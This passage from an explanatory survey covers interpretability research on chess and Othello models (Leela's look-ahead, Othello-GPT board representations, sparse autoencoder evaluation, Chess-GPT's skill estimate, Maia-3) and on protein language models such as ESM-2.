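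The opponent's replies had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle when they landed on squares not shared with another move, although probes could decode them. This result fits look-ahead less well, because a player who looks ahead has to consider replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their dataset may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

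### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns

A commenter on Jenner's post offered a different explanation for all this evidence. Leela may have learned that the knight move to g6 tends to work when the king is on h8, a white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that recognises this pattern needs information about h4, so corrupting h4 would spoil its choice of move even if the network never looks ahead.

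On this view, the difference lies in how the network handles new positions. If no bishop ever blocked this checkmate in the training data, a network that relies on the pattern would play the sacrifice even when a bishop can block the rook move. A network that looks ahead would calculate the rook move and the bishop's block, and so would not play the sacrifice.

Jenner answered that there is a continuum between pattern matching and planning. A network could learn a pattern for a rook checkmate on particular squares, for any rook checkmate along a particular file, for any rook checkmate at all, or for something more general still. He places Leela somewhere in the middle, citing attention heads that do the same job in many different positions. Cruz's finding that L12H12 behaves similarly at different depths supports this view. However, a network that had learned a general pattern could also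 behave this way, and Cruz writes that he cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The critic then tested Leela's behaviour. Leela has a second output, the value, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. If the network finds a move by looking ahead to the checkmate, its estimated chance of winning should be high. The critic collected chess problems by human composers, which differ from positions in ordinary games, and kept 1,895 with only one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. When it found the first move of a forced checkmate, its estimated chance of winning was only about 40 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent when it missed the move. Its success rate was no lower for longer checkmates, although a person calculating the moves would find them harder. When White had far fewer pieces, the estimate fell towards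 zero even if Leela had chosen the winning move.

This is good evidence that Leela often picks such moves without calculating why they win. Jenner agreed, but thought the problems were too hard for Leela and many of its correct answers were lucky. He had meant his own filter to remove such cases. Both sets of results can be true because they concern different positions. In the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues also show that their findings hold for the value output, so information about the third move affects Leela's estimate of its chances on their puzzles. Jenner thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the critic concedes that the network may occasionally use it.

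A decisive experiment must control what is in the network's training data. The critic proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether checkmate is forced, while removing one tactical motif from the checkmate examples only. A network that looks ahead could still predict checkmates that use the motif by following its own moves to the end. Jenner expected this to work for a narrow motif but was unsure about a broad one. He added that the outcome would depend on how much computation the two predictions share, which makes the result harder to interpret. Cruz suggests testing Leela on positions unlike its training data, or on chess with slightly altered rules. Nobody in this exchange has run either experiment. Chess engines generate their own training games, so withholding a motif should be much easier than removing an idea from human text.

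### Decomposing the whole network

Patching one square or head at a time shows where information matters but little about what it represents. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) breaks an entire Leela network into features. The network is BT4, a newer and stronger version. Without search, it solves 99.6 per cent of Lichess puzzles with a checkmate in one and 70.7 per cent of those with a checkmate in five. The critic expected this decline from a network that looks ahead, but it also fits a network that recognises patterns, because long patterns are rarer than short ones.

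Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP layer and a low-rank sparse attention module, or Lorsa, for each attention layer. Each Lorsa replaces the layer's 32 heads with 16,384 much smaller ones. Each small head passes a single number between squares, and only 30 are active on any square. A researcher can therefore see which square a signal came from as well as where it arrived. Each transcoder also has 16,384 features, so there are about 490,000 features across the 15 layers, counting each small head as one.

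Each replacement explains more than 60 per cent of the variance in the original layer's output, but the replacements for attention modules in the middle layers explain less than the others. The researchers ran their interventions on the original network, so the unexplained part still influenced its moves but is missing from their account of how the network chose them.

In chess, researchers can check a feature's description with code. Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of 21 features and compared it with the squares where the feature was active. Precision is the share of those squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active.

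| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Square holds one of the player's own pawns | 100 | 100 |
| Own bishop can reach the square | 98.7 | 85.8 |
| Target square of the network's preferred move | 99.2 | 78.7 |
| Own queen or rook could give checkmate from the square | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate on the square | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| Starting square of the network's preferred move | 88.0 | 1.7 |

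These checks are stricter than asking whether a description sounds right, and they show that simple features match their descriptions better than tactical features do. A recall of 1.7 per cent means the feature is inactive on nearly every square its description covers. Lin and colleagues think the network divides such concepts more finely than their rules do. That is possible, but the description would then be incomplete. The 21 features are a tiny, hand-picked sample, and the rules for preferred moves test a feature against the network's own output rather than facts about the board.

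Three chess players rated how consistent each feature's activity looked on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing the feature's type. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and single neurons 2.05. The Lorsa score may be too low, because the players did not see where each signal came from. Lin and colleagues also tried labelling features automatically, but language models struggled to produce reliable descriptions even when given the board and the active squares.

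### A missed checkmate

The most detailed example is a position in which BT4 misses a checkmate in one. White can mate with Qxh7+, where the queen takes a pawn on h7 and is protected by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture, fxg7+, and 26.1 per cent for another queen capture, Qxd7.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues removed active features one at a time and recorded how the probability of each move changed. They kept the 200 most influential features for each move, then measured how removing one feature changed those in later layers. They call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway.

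Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the information that the bishop controls h7. Blocking the route from d3 to h7 in all three lowered the probability of Qxh7+ from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent, so other parts of the network must carry the same information. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered the probability to 0.7 per cent. This result is less informative, because subtracting a feature twice does more than remove it and may push the network into a state that it never reaches in play.

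Black's rook on f7 cannot defend the pawn on h7 because a black knight on g7 blocks it. One feature marks the squares that the rook does cover, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the checkmating move Qxh7+ fell to 9.3 per cent. This test is more convincing because it changes one fact in the network's representation of the board, at a strength the feature already has in this position, and the result is what we would expect if the pawn were defended.

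The explanation for the mistake itself is weaker. Removing White's g2 pawn, which is far from the attack, raises the probability of Qxh7+ to 91.7 per cent, and removing the feature that detects this pawn raises it to 90.6 per cent. According to Lin and colleagues, the pawn makes the network treat the queen on h3 as safely protected and so favour moving her less. As evidence, they report that removing the pawn feature weakens a queen-exchange feature by 37 per cent. But when they suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, the probability of Qxh7+ rose by less than 4 percentage points, out of the 62 to be explained. How the pawn leads to the mistake is still mostly unknown.

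Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for BT4's top two moves in many positions. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by only 7 per cent on average, so the network seems to assess different moves largely in parallel. They also studied the knight sacrifice on g6, where features for a rook attack were active on h4 and a Lorsa feature passed that information back to g6. Using a different method on a different Leela network, they thus found the same route that Jenner and colleagues had reported, though only in one puzzle.

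### Human games and Jenner's verdict

Leela learned without human games, but researchers used them to study it. Jenner and Cruz used puzzles from Lichess games, and Lin and colleagues trained their transcoders and Lorsas on positions from Lichess games. These games supplied only positions, so self-play could probably replace them, although sacrifices of the right kind might be rarer there. Removing people from the interpretation would be harder. Players wrote the rules and rated the features, and an attempt to have a language model do the labelling failed.

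In his post, Jenner says the project went well as science but was "only mildly useful for AI safety". He had expected to need new techniques, but activation patching and probing were enough, apart from the weak-network filter and the unusual form of the probe. He had no previous experience with interpretability, and the work took him three to four months full-time. Finding evidence of look-ahead was much easier than understanding how Leela looks ahead.

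Jenner also gives reasons to expect less from other models. Look-ahead is unusually useful in chess, and the mechanisms he found are much less common in ordinary positions than in his puzzles. The rules of chess define every position and move exactly, and a stronger engine can usually give the correct reason for a move. Researchers studying a language model would often lack both. Even for Leela, Jenner doubts that his results could show whether the network aims to win or pursues another goal that usually coincides with winning.

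## Othello and chess models with a known board state

Leela receives the whole position as input, so the location of every piece is available from its first layer. Other game models receive only a list of moves, such as "e4 e5 Nf3", and learn to predict the next one, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. If such a model represents the board, it must have computed that representation from the moves.

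A short program can replay the moves a model is given and compute the true board at every step, so researchers can check an interpretation exactly. If they think a direction in the activations means "knight on f3", they can test this on thousands of positions. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess for this reason. The state of the world behind ordinary text is much harder to determine.

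### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so finding out who holds a square means following much of the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games. A program generated the games by picking random legal moves, so they contain no strategy or human decisions. The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and the tokens carry no information about which squares are adjacent. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent after. The researchers also trained a copy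 on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent on games it had not seen, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

"Emergent World Representations" trained a probe for each square of the Othello board to classify it as empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 per cent on the trained network, not much better than 26.7 per cent on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent on the trained network, but above 25 per cent on the random one.

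A probe with a hidden layer might do some of the computation itself, so Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board state that the probe decodes. They picked a square, such as one holding a white disc, and adjusted the activation step by step until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise partly restore the original board. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or extra move as an error. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12.

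The method worked just as well on boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the stronger result because the network never encountered such boards in training, so it cannot have learned separately which moves go with them.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear one by changing the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than "black" or "white". This raised the accuracy of the best linear probe from 75 to 99.6 per cent.

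A simplified example shows why the labels matter. Suppose one number in the activation, *m*, is 1 when a square holds a disc of the player to move and −1 when it holds an opponent's disc. A black disc then gives 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc does the opposite. Over a whole game, both colours produce both values about equally often, so no threshold on *m* can separate black discs from white ones.

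A probe also needs information about whose turn it is to recover the colour. If *t* is 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, the colour is *m* × *t*, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. Multiplying *m* and *t* requires a probe with a hidden layer, because a linear probe can only add them. The more complex probe in the first study was therefore reading real information, and it needed the extra complexity only to convert that information into colours.

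The old accuracy of 75 per cent fits this explanation. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, and empty squares are easy to detect because every move in the list fills one. A probe that identified all the empty squares and guessed each disc's colour would be right about three quarters of the time.

The new labels also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the older step-by-step method. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method. They also found that some attention heads look only at the current player's past moves and others only at the opponent's, a separation the network would need to label discs "mine" and "yours".

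The network receives only moves, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so colour is a less natural label for the network than for a person looking at the board. Nanda and colleagues cite the original colour labels as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Some of the low probe scores in AlphaZero's later layers may have a similar cause. In Othello, the mistake was easy to confirm once someone had thought of the alternative labels, because a program could relabel every square.

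Even with the right labels, the board state does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. Late in the game, researchers can often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has a simpler method for these positions, since most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still changes its predictions at this stage, so it probably uses both the board and the simpler method.

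The basic finding has held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without using labels.

The evidence that Othello networks track the board is weaker for those trained on human games. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on championship games, and it predicted illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues showing that such a network may treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another, even though both openings lead to the same board. The version trained on random games does not have this problem. The difference may be due to the amount of data rather than to human play, because there were only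 about 140,000 championship games, compared with 20 million random ones.

### Grading sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are hard to evaluate on ordinary language models because nobody has a list of the features they should find. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) wrote such lists for Othello and chess in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and another 500 on Chess-GPT, a network of the same design that predicts human chess games.

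Each item on a list is a property that is either true or false of a board. For chess, there are 768 basic properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. There is also a list of strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned, which the researchers based partly on the AlphaZero study. They count an SAE feature as "on" when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, and they measure how well it detects a property with the F1 score:

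F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first of their two measures, coverage, finds the best single feature for each property *g* in the list *G* and averages the scores:

coverage = (1/|*G*|) Σ_g max_i F1(feature *i*, property *g*)

The second, board reconstruction, allows features to work together. The researchers use one set of games to find all the features that detect a property with at least 95 per cent precision. On a second set, *D*, they predict that the property is present whenever any of those features is on. They then compare the predicted pieces with the real ones on each board *b*:

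reconstruction = (1/|*D*|) Σ_b F1(predicted pieces, actual pieces on *b*)

Suppose four out of ten positions have a white knight on f3. One feature is on in two of them, another is on in the other two, and neither is on anywhere else. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the knight contributes an F1 score of 0.67 to coverage. For reconstruction, the two features together are enough to identify the knight every time. If a board has ten pieces and the features correctly identify eight of them, with no false positives, the board's F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.89.

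The best scores that Karvonen and colleagues report for the basic properties are:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly recovered structure that the models learned in training, but missed some of the information that linear probes could recover. The gap may be larger than it appears from these figures, since a more detailed table in the same paper lists the best chess SAEs at only 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

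The probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them on the correct answers for each property, while the SAEs had no labels. Low coverage also doesn't always mean that an SAE has failed. Many features detected combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3, and a network might represent the board using such combinations. An SAE that finds them gets lower coverage because the researchers defined the properties one square at a time. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the researchers' preconceptions.

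The results for strategic properties in chess were more mixed, and some of the scores look less impressive next to those from a network with random weights:

| Property | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player can still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| The player could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
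| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The SAEs scored almost no higher on "could give check" than SAEs applied to an untrained network with random weights. One likely reason is that F1 can be high for a common property even when a feature carries no information about it. If a property holds in 35 per cent of positions, a feature that is always on has a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.52. Castling is different because a player's right to castle can often be guessed from how long the game has lasted. Without the random network for comparison, both scores would have looked like evidence of chess knowledge.

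### Annealing the sparsity penalty

Karvonen and colleagues also used these measures to test a new way of training SAEs. Their method, *p*-annealing, changes the sparsity penalty by raising each feature strength *z* to a power before adding them up:

penalty = λ Σ_i z_i^p

The power *p* starts at 1, which gives the usual penalty, and falls to 0.2 during training. When *p* is 1, one feature at strength 1 adds the same penalty as two features at strength 0.5. When *p* is 0.2, the single feature still adds 1 but the pair adds 1.74, so training pushes the SAE more strongly toward using fewer features. It also pushes less strongly toward shrinking them. Reducing a strength from 1 to 0.95 lowers the usual penalty by 0.05, but lowers the penalty by only 0.01 when *p* is 0.2.

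Training tends to get stuck in a poor solution if *p* starts low. The researchers therefore start with a higher *p*, which makes the problem easier, and lower it gradually, adjusting λ to keep the penalty's overall strength about the same.

SAEs trained this way had better coverage than standard ones and roughly matched Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is. Gated SAEs need 50 per cent more computation each time they run. The new measures also showed that dictionaries with 8,192 features recovered more of the board than those with 4,096, although the two sizes scored equally well on the older measures of sparsity and the network's performance with reconstructed activations. Annealing does not solve every problem with sparsity. In the earlier example where an attacked queen and an advancing pawn looked like a weak check, a lower *p* still favours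 the wrong explanation.

In 2026, Cao and colleagues used the same tests to compare eight kinds of SAE on Othello-GPT, including *p*-annealed and Gated SAEs. They chose versions with similar sparsity, about 220 active features per activation, yet the board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. An SAE's sparsity is therefore a poor predictor of how much of the board it captures.

They then tried the SAEs on a practical task, detecting an illegal move inserted into an otherwise ordinary game. A linear probe trained on labelled examples scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their unlabelled method measures how far the activation moves from one turn to the next, and compares the turns before and after the suspect move. It ranked the illegal move higher 68 per cent of the time using the original activations,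 and about 75 per cent using the features of a Gated SAE.

Cao and colleagues also describe a 2025 project in which Singh and colleagues used the true board to interpret single neurons. Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron to turn its activity into a rule about the board, and found that neurons for the trapping rule were concentrated in layers 5 and 6. Like the SAE scores, this method requires only the rules of the game and a list of properties to look for.

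### Chess-GPT's estimate of skill

Othello-GPT learned from random moves, so there were no players for it to represent. By contrast, Karvonen (2024) trained Chess-GPT on 16 million human games from Lichess to predict the next character of the game record, as described in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. The record contained moves but no ratings, names or comments.

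The larger of two versions, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent on a random network. Karvonen also erased a piece from the network's representation by subtracting the probe's direction for it. He chose a piece the network was about to move, so without the edit only about 41 per cent of its moves would have been legal on a board missing that piece. With the edit, 92 per cent were legal. The edit also blurred the network's representation of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

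Knowing how strong a player is helps to predict the next move, so Karvonen looked for an estimate of skill in the model's activations. He trained a linear probe to tell whether White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the trained model and 69.3 per cent of the time on a random network. Some of the information is therefore easy to extract from the moves, but training made much more of it available.

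He then tested whether the network uses this estimate. He averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted one average from the other to get a skill direction. He added or subtracted this direction while the network played Stockfish at its lowest level. Some games started normally, and others started after 20 random moves.

| Starting position | Normal win rate (%) | Skill added (%) | Skill subtracted (%) |
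|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The drop in win rate when Karvonen subtracted the skill vector is weak evidence on its own, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. He reduced this concern by keeping the share of legal moves above 98 per cent. The improvement when he added the vector in games that began with random moves is more convincing, because damage would be unlikely to make the network win more than twice as often.

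Karvonen's probe classified 99.4 per cent of the games with random openings as played by weak players. His explanation is that the network then predicted the moves weak players would make, although it was able to play better ones. Adding the skill direction recovered part of that ability.

Chess-GPT therefore contains a very limited human model. It may amount to a single estimate of how good the moves have been, and it also responds to random moves that no weak player made. There is no evidence that it represents what players believe, want or feel. Still, its only information about the players was their moves, and it learned to estimate their skill because doing so improved its predictions. Estimating how people differ would likewise improve any network's predictions of their decisions if those differences are consistent, even if its training data included no text about people.

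### One architecture for engines and people

Chess-GPT and Leela differ in their inputs, architecture and training task as well as their data. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it uses one architecture, a transformer with a token for each square, for both a strong engine and a model of human players.

The engine, Leela-CF, was trained on self-play games from a version of Leela to predict the moves preferred by Leela's search and the result of the game. Without search, Leela-CF was stronger than earlier networks tested the same way, including the 270-million-parameter transformer whose concepts Lomasov and colleagues studied. In the full engine, with search, it added more than 100 rating points over an older Leela network.

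Maia-3, the human model, was trained on fast games played by people on Lichess. It takes the board and both players' ratings as input and predicts the move the person made. Its largest version was right 57.1 per cent of the time on a test set of 884,049 positions. The previous best was 55.9 per cent, from a network more than four times the size that also used search.

Each rating *k* enters Maia-3 as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for the weakest play and one for the strongest:

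*e*ₖ = γ*e*_weak + (1 − γ)*e*_strong, where γ = (5000 − *k*)/5000

A player rated 1500, for example, is represented by a mix of 70 per cent of the weak vector and 30 per cent of the strong one. A researcher can therefore model a different player by changing one number, without altering the board or the network's weights.

Past moves can also give a model information about the player. Apart from a few rules, such as those on castling and repetition, the best move in chess depends only on the current board. Yet Maia-3 predicted human moves substantially better when it also received the previous seven positions. Monroe and colleagues had expected this because people form plans and reveal weaknesses as they play. The improvement does not prove that the network represents plans, since earlier positions may also help in simpler ways, such as by showing which part of the board a player has been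 concentrating on.

The comparison shows that architecture does not determine whether a network models people, since the same design can learn to find the best move or a typical human one, depending on its training games and target. It is still unclear how much the two networks differ internally. Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Maia-3 and found features for forks, pins and other chess patterns, but they did not compare these with features from Leela-CF. They also did not grade them against the board, the way Karvonen and colleagues graded SAE features. It would be natural to look for features that appear only in Maia-3, such as one for moves that weak players overlook.

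### How skill changes the computation in Maia-3

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used Maia-3's rating input to study which attention heads affect its move scores at different skill levels. He used the 23-million-parameter version, which has eight layers of 16 attention heads each. For a given move, he removed one head at a time and recorded how much the network's score for that move changed, repeating this at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500.

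He summarised the results as a centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by the size of each head's effect. Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 have a total effect of 1. The centre of mass is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3. If the total effect of layer 6 grows to 3 while that of layer 2 stays the same, the centre of mass moves to 4.

The main test used knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, along with similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the centre of mass moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 layers deeper for the other pieces. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces.

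The shift may occur simply because the network becomes more confident in good moves at higher ratings. Litman checked this with blunders, which become less likely as the rating rises. The centre of mass for blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, and the centre of mass for quiet moves moved deeper too. There seems to be a general shift, with an additional shift for certain tactics.

The pattern resembles the example with layers 2 and 6. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest, and together accounted for 30 per cent of the total effect. One of them seems to connect squares that are a knight's move apart. Litman suggests that the early head does a basic calculation at every skill level, while the later heads add more specialised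 calculations when the network predicts the moves of stronger players.

He also notes that skilled people plan further ahead, but his results give little support to that comparison. If the deeper layers were calculating longer lines, checkmates in three moves should shift more than checkmates in one, but they did not. The study also has a single author and concentrates on one network size, although he reports that early results for the other two sizes agree.

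Even so, the experiment suggests that a researcher who mapped the important heads at a rating of 700 would miss much of what the same network does at 2500. It also suggests that the network's model of the player is not a separate part that someone could find and delete, because the rating changes the contribution of heads in several layers, and these heads also do the chess calculations.

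## Protein language models

Researchers have used databases of what biologists know about each protein to test SAEs, transcoders and circuit tracing on models that learned from amino acids instead of words. These databases are the closest substitute for the exact board that a program can compute for a chess network, but they have gaps.

### Predicting hidden amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists write each of the 20 standard amino acids as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. A protein language model takes this string with some letters hidden and gives a probability for each amino acid at every hidden position. A model trained this way uses the letters on both sides of a hidden position, whereas most chatbots predict each token only from the ones before it.

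To guess well, the model needs to learn which amino acids occur together. If two positions are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one may survive only if the other changes to fit. Across millions of sequences, this leaves a correlation that the model can learn. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains that a model trained only on sequences can pick up structural information because the sequence determines the structure.

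The protein model is a transformer with the same kinds of attention heads and MLP layers as a language model, and it has activations for each amino acid instead of each text token. Interpretability tools therefore need little adaptation. The results are harder to interpret, because most people could guess what ten sentences that activate a feature have in common, but they couldn't do this with ten amino acid sequences.

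### Matching features to a database

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on the smallest model in ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models. The model has six layers, and each layer produces an activation of 320 numbers for every amino acid. The SAE for each layer has 10,240 features. *Nature Methods* published the study in 2025.

To find out what the features represent, Simon and Zou compared them with Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators mark the parts of each protein that have a known role. These include binding sites and domains, which are sections of a protein that fold or function as a unit. The comparison covered 433 such concepts in 50,000 proteins. They used half of the proteins to match features with concepts and the other half to test the matches.

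One of the features is active at two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which belongs to enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test set has 45 of these proteins. If each has one such domain, the feature marks 90 amino acids correctly and none incorrectly, so its precision is 1. But the domains are long, and the feature is inactive on nearly all of their amino acids. Its recall is only 0.011, which gives

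F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) = 0.02

By this measure the feature is almost useless, although it found every domain without a single false alarm. Simon and Zou therefore count recall by domain:

recall = domains with at least one correct activation / all domains

The feature now has a recall of 45/45 = 1 and an F1 score of 1.

This version of recall is very easy to satisfy for long domains. A feature that switched on at random for 5 per cent of all amino acids would almost certainly hit a domain of 180 amino acids at least once. Only low precision would show that the feature was random, and a random feature's precision equals the share of all amino acids that belong to the concept. That share is tiny for a rare domain, but if a concept covered a third of all amino acids, the random feature would have an F1 score of 0.5, the threshold that Simon and Zou used for a match.

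To check for this problem, they shuffled the weights of ESM-2, trained new SAEs on the shuffled network and repeated the comparison. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so neither the lenient recall nor the large number of features can explain the original matches. Hundreds of the new features did match a single type of amino acid, because even a shuffled network gives different amino acids different activations. A feature for tyrosine recombinases is therefore evidence that the network learned something, but a feature for glycine, one of the 20 amino acids, is not.

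The study's best-known result compares SAE features with single neurons. Up to 2,548 features per layer clearly matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered 143 concepts, while the neurons covered 15. Simon and Zou call this strong evidence of superposition. But the raw counts exaggerate the difference, because each SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The matches make up at most 25 per cent of features and 14 per cent of neurons. Even 25 per cent may be too high, since Simon and Zou also report that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20 per cent of features. They describe counting pairs of features and concepts, so a feature that matched two concepts may have been counted twice. The wider range of concepts is better evidence, though having more features also gives each concept more chances of a match.

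### Features without a match

Most features match nothing in Swiss-Prot. If an SAE feature in Othello-GPT matches no property on the researchers' list, they can write a new property and have a program check it on every board, but biologists often cannot do this. According to a forum post on open problems in interpreting biological models, an "unannotated" feature might reflect new biology, an incomplete database, a mix of several things, a technical artefact or a failed interpretation. Incomplete databases are a common problem. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a leading database of short motifs held only about 350 in 2025, because identifying one takes slow laboratory work.

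Gaps in Swiss-Prot's labels also lower the scores of features that do match. One InterPLM feature is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a group of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activate this feature have the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The scoring counted the exception as a false positive, but InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix motif in it, so the feature was probably right and Swiss-Prot incomplete. Another feature suggested possible binding sites for certain molecules in several unlabelled proteins, but Simon and Zou say these still need validation.

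A second database is only a partly independent check, because curators assign many labels based on a protein's resemblance to a better-studied one, and a model trained on sequences can pick up the same resemblance. Laboratory measurements are more independent. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used experiments that measure how well thousands of mutated proteins still work. Proteins had lost more function when the mutation silenced an annotated feature at more positions. The researchers had not used these measurements to find the features. They could run the same test on unmatched features. If silencing one of these predicted a loss of function, the feature would probably represent something real, even if nobody could name it.

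Steering also works without annotations. Simon and Zou found three features that are active where glycine occurs at every third position, as it does in collagen. They took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three positions later, and raised these features only on the visible glycine. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. In a longer sequence, the effect continued at further multiples of three and faded by about the fifth. Features for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers raised them. This is good causal evidence, but it covers a very simple pattern and only a few sequences.

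### Automatic labelling

Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, to describe features that Swiss-Prot does not cover. For each of 1,200 features, they gave Claude a table of proteins with their Swiss-Prot entries, the feature's highest activation in each protein and the positions where it was active. Claude wrote a description of the feature and used it to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. The correlation hardly depended on how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the method also works for many features without a match.

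The test is easier than it may seem. Claude made its predictions from each protein's Swiss-Prot entry, which can include the protein's name, its family and a description of its function. Some of the proteins were randomly sampled from those that did not activate the feature, and these are easy to distinguish from members of the right family. Claude also had to predict only how strongly a protein would activate the feature, not where. Claude did worse on a feature for a structural motif that Swiss-Prot does not annotate and that occurs in proteins with unrelated functions.

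Simon and Zou report the comparison with a shuffled network for the database matches but not for Claude's descriptions. That control matters because automated interpretability metrics "do not distinguish trained and random transformers", according to the title of a paper cited in the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026).

Human text enters this procedure through both Claude's training and the database entries. The usual alternative is for an expert to interpret the features. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that working out what SAE features mean physically still depends heavily on manual analysis.

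### Generic and family-specific features

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a larger, 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and asked how general the features are. Some respond to a property found in many kinds of protein, such as a disordered region with no fixed shape. Others respond strongly only within one protein family. One, for example, is active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down antibiotics, and barely responds to similar helices elsewhere.

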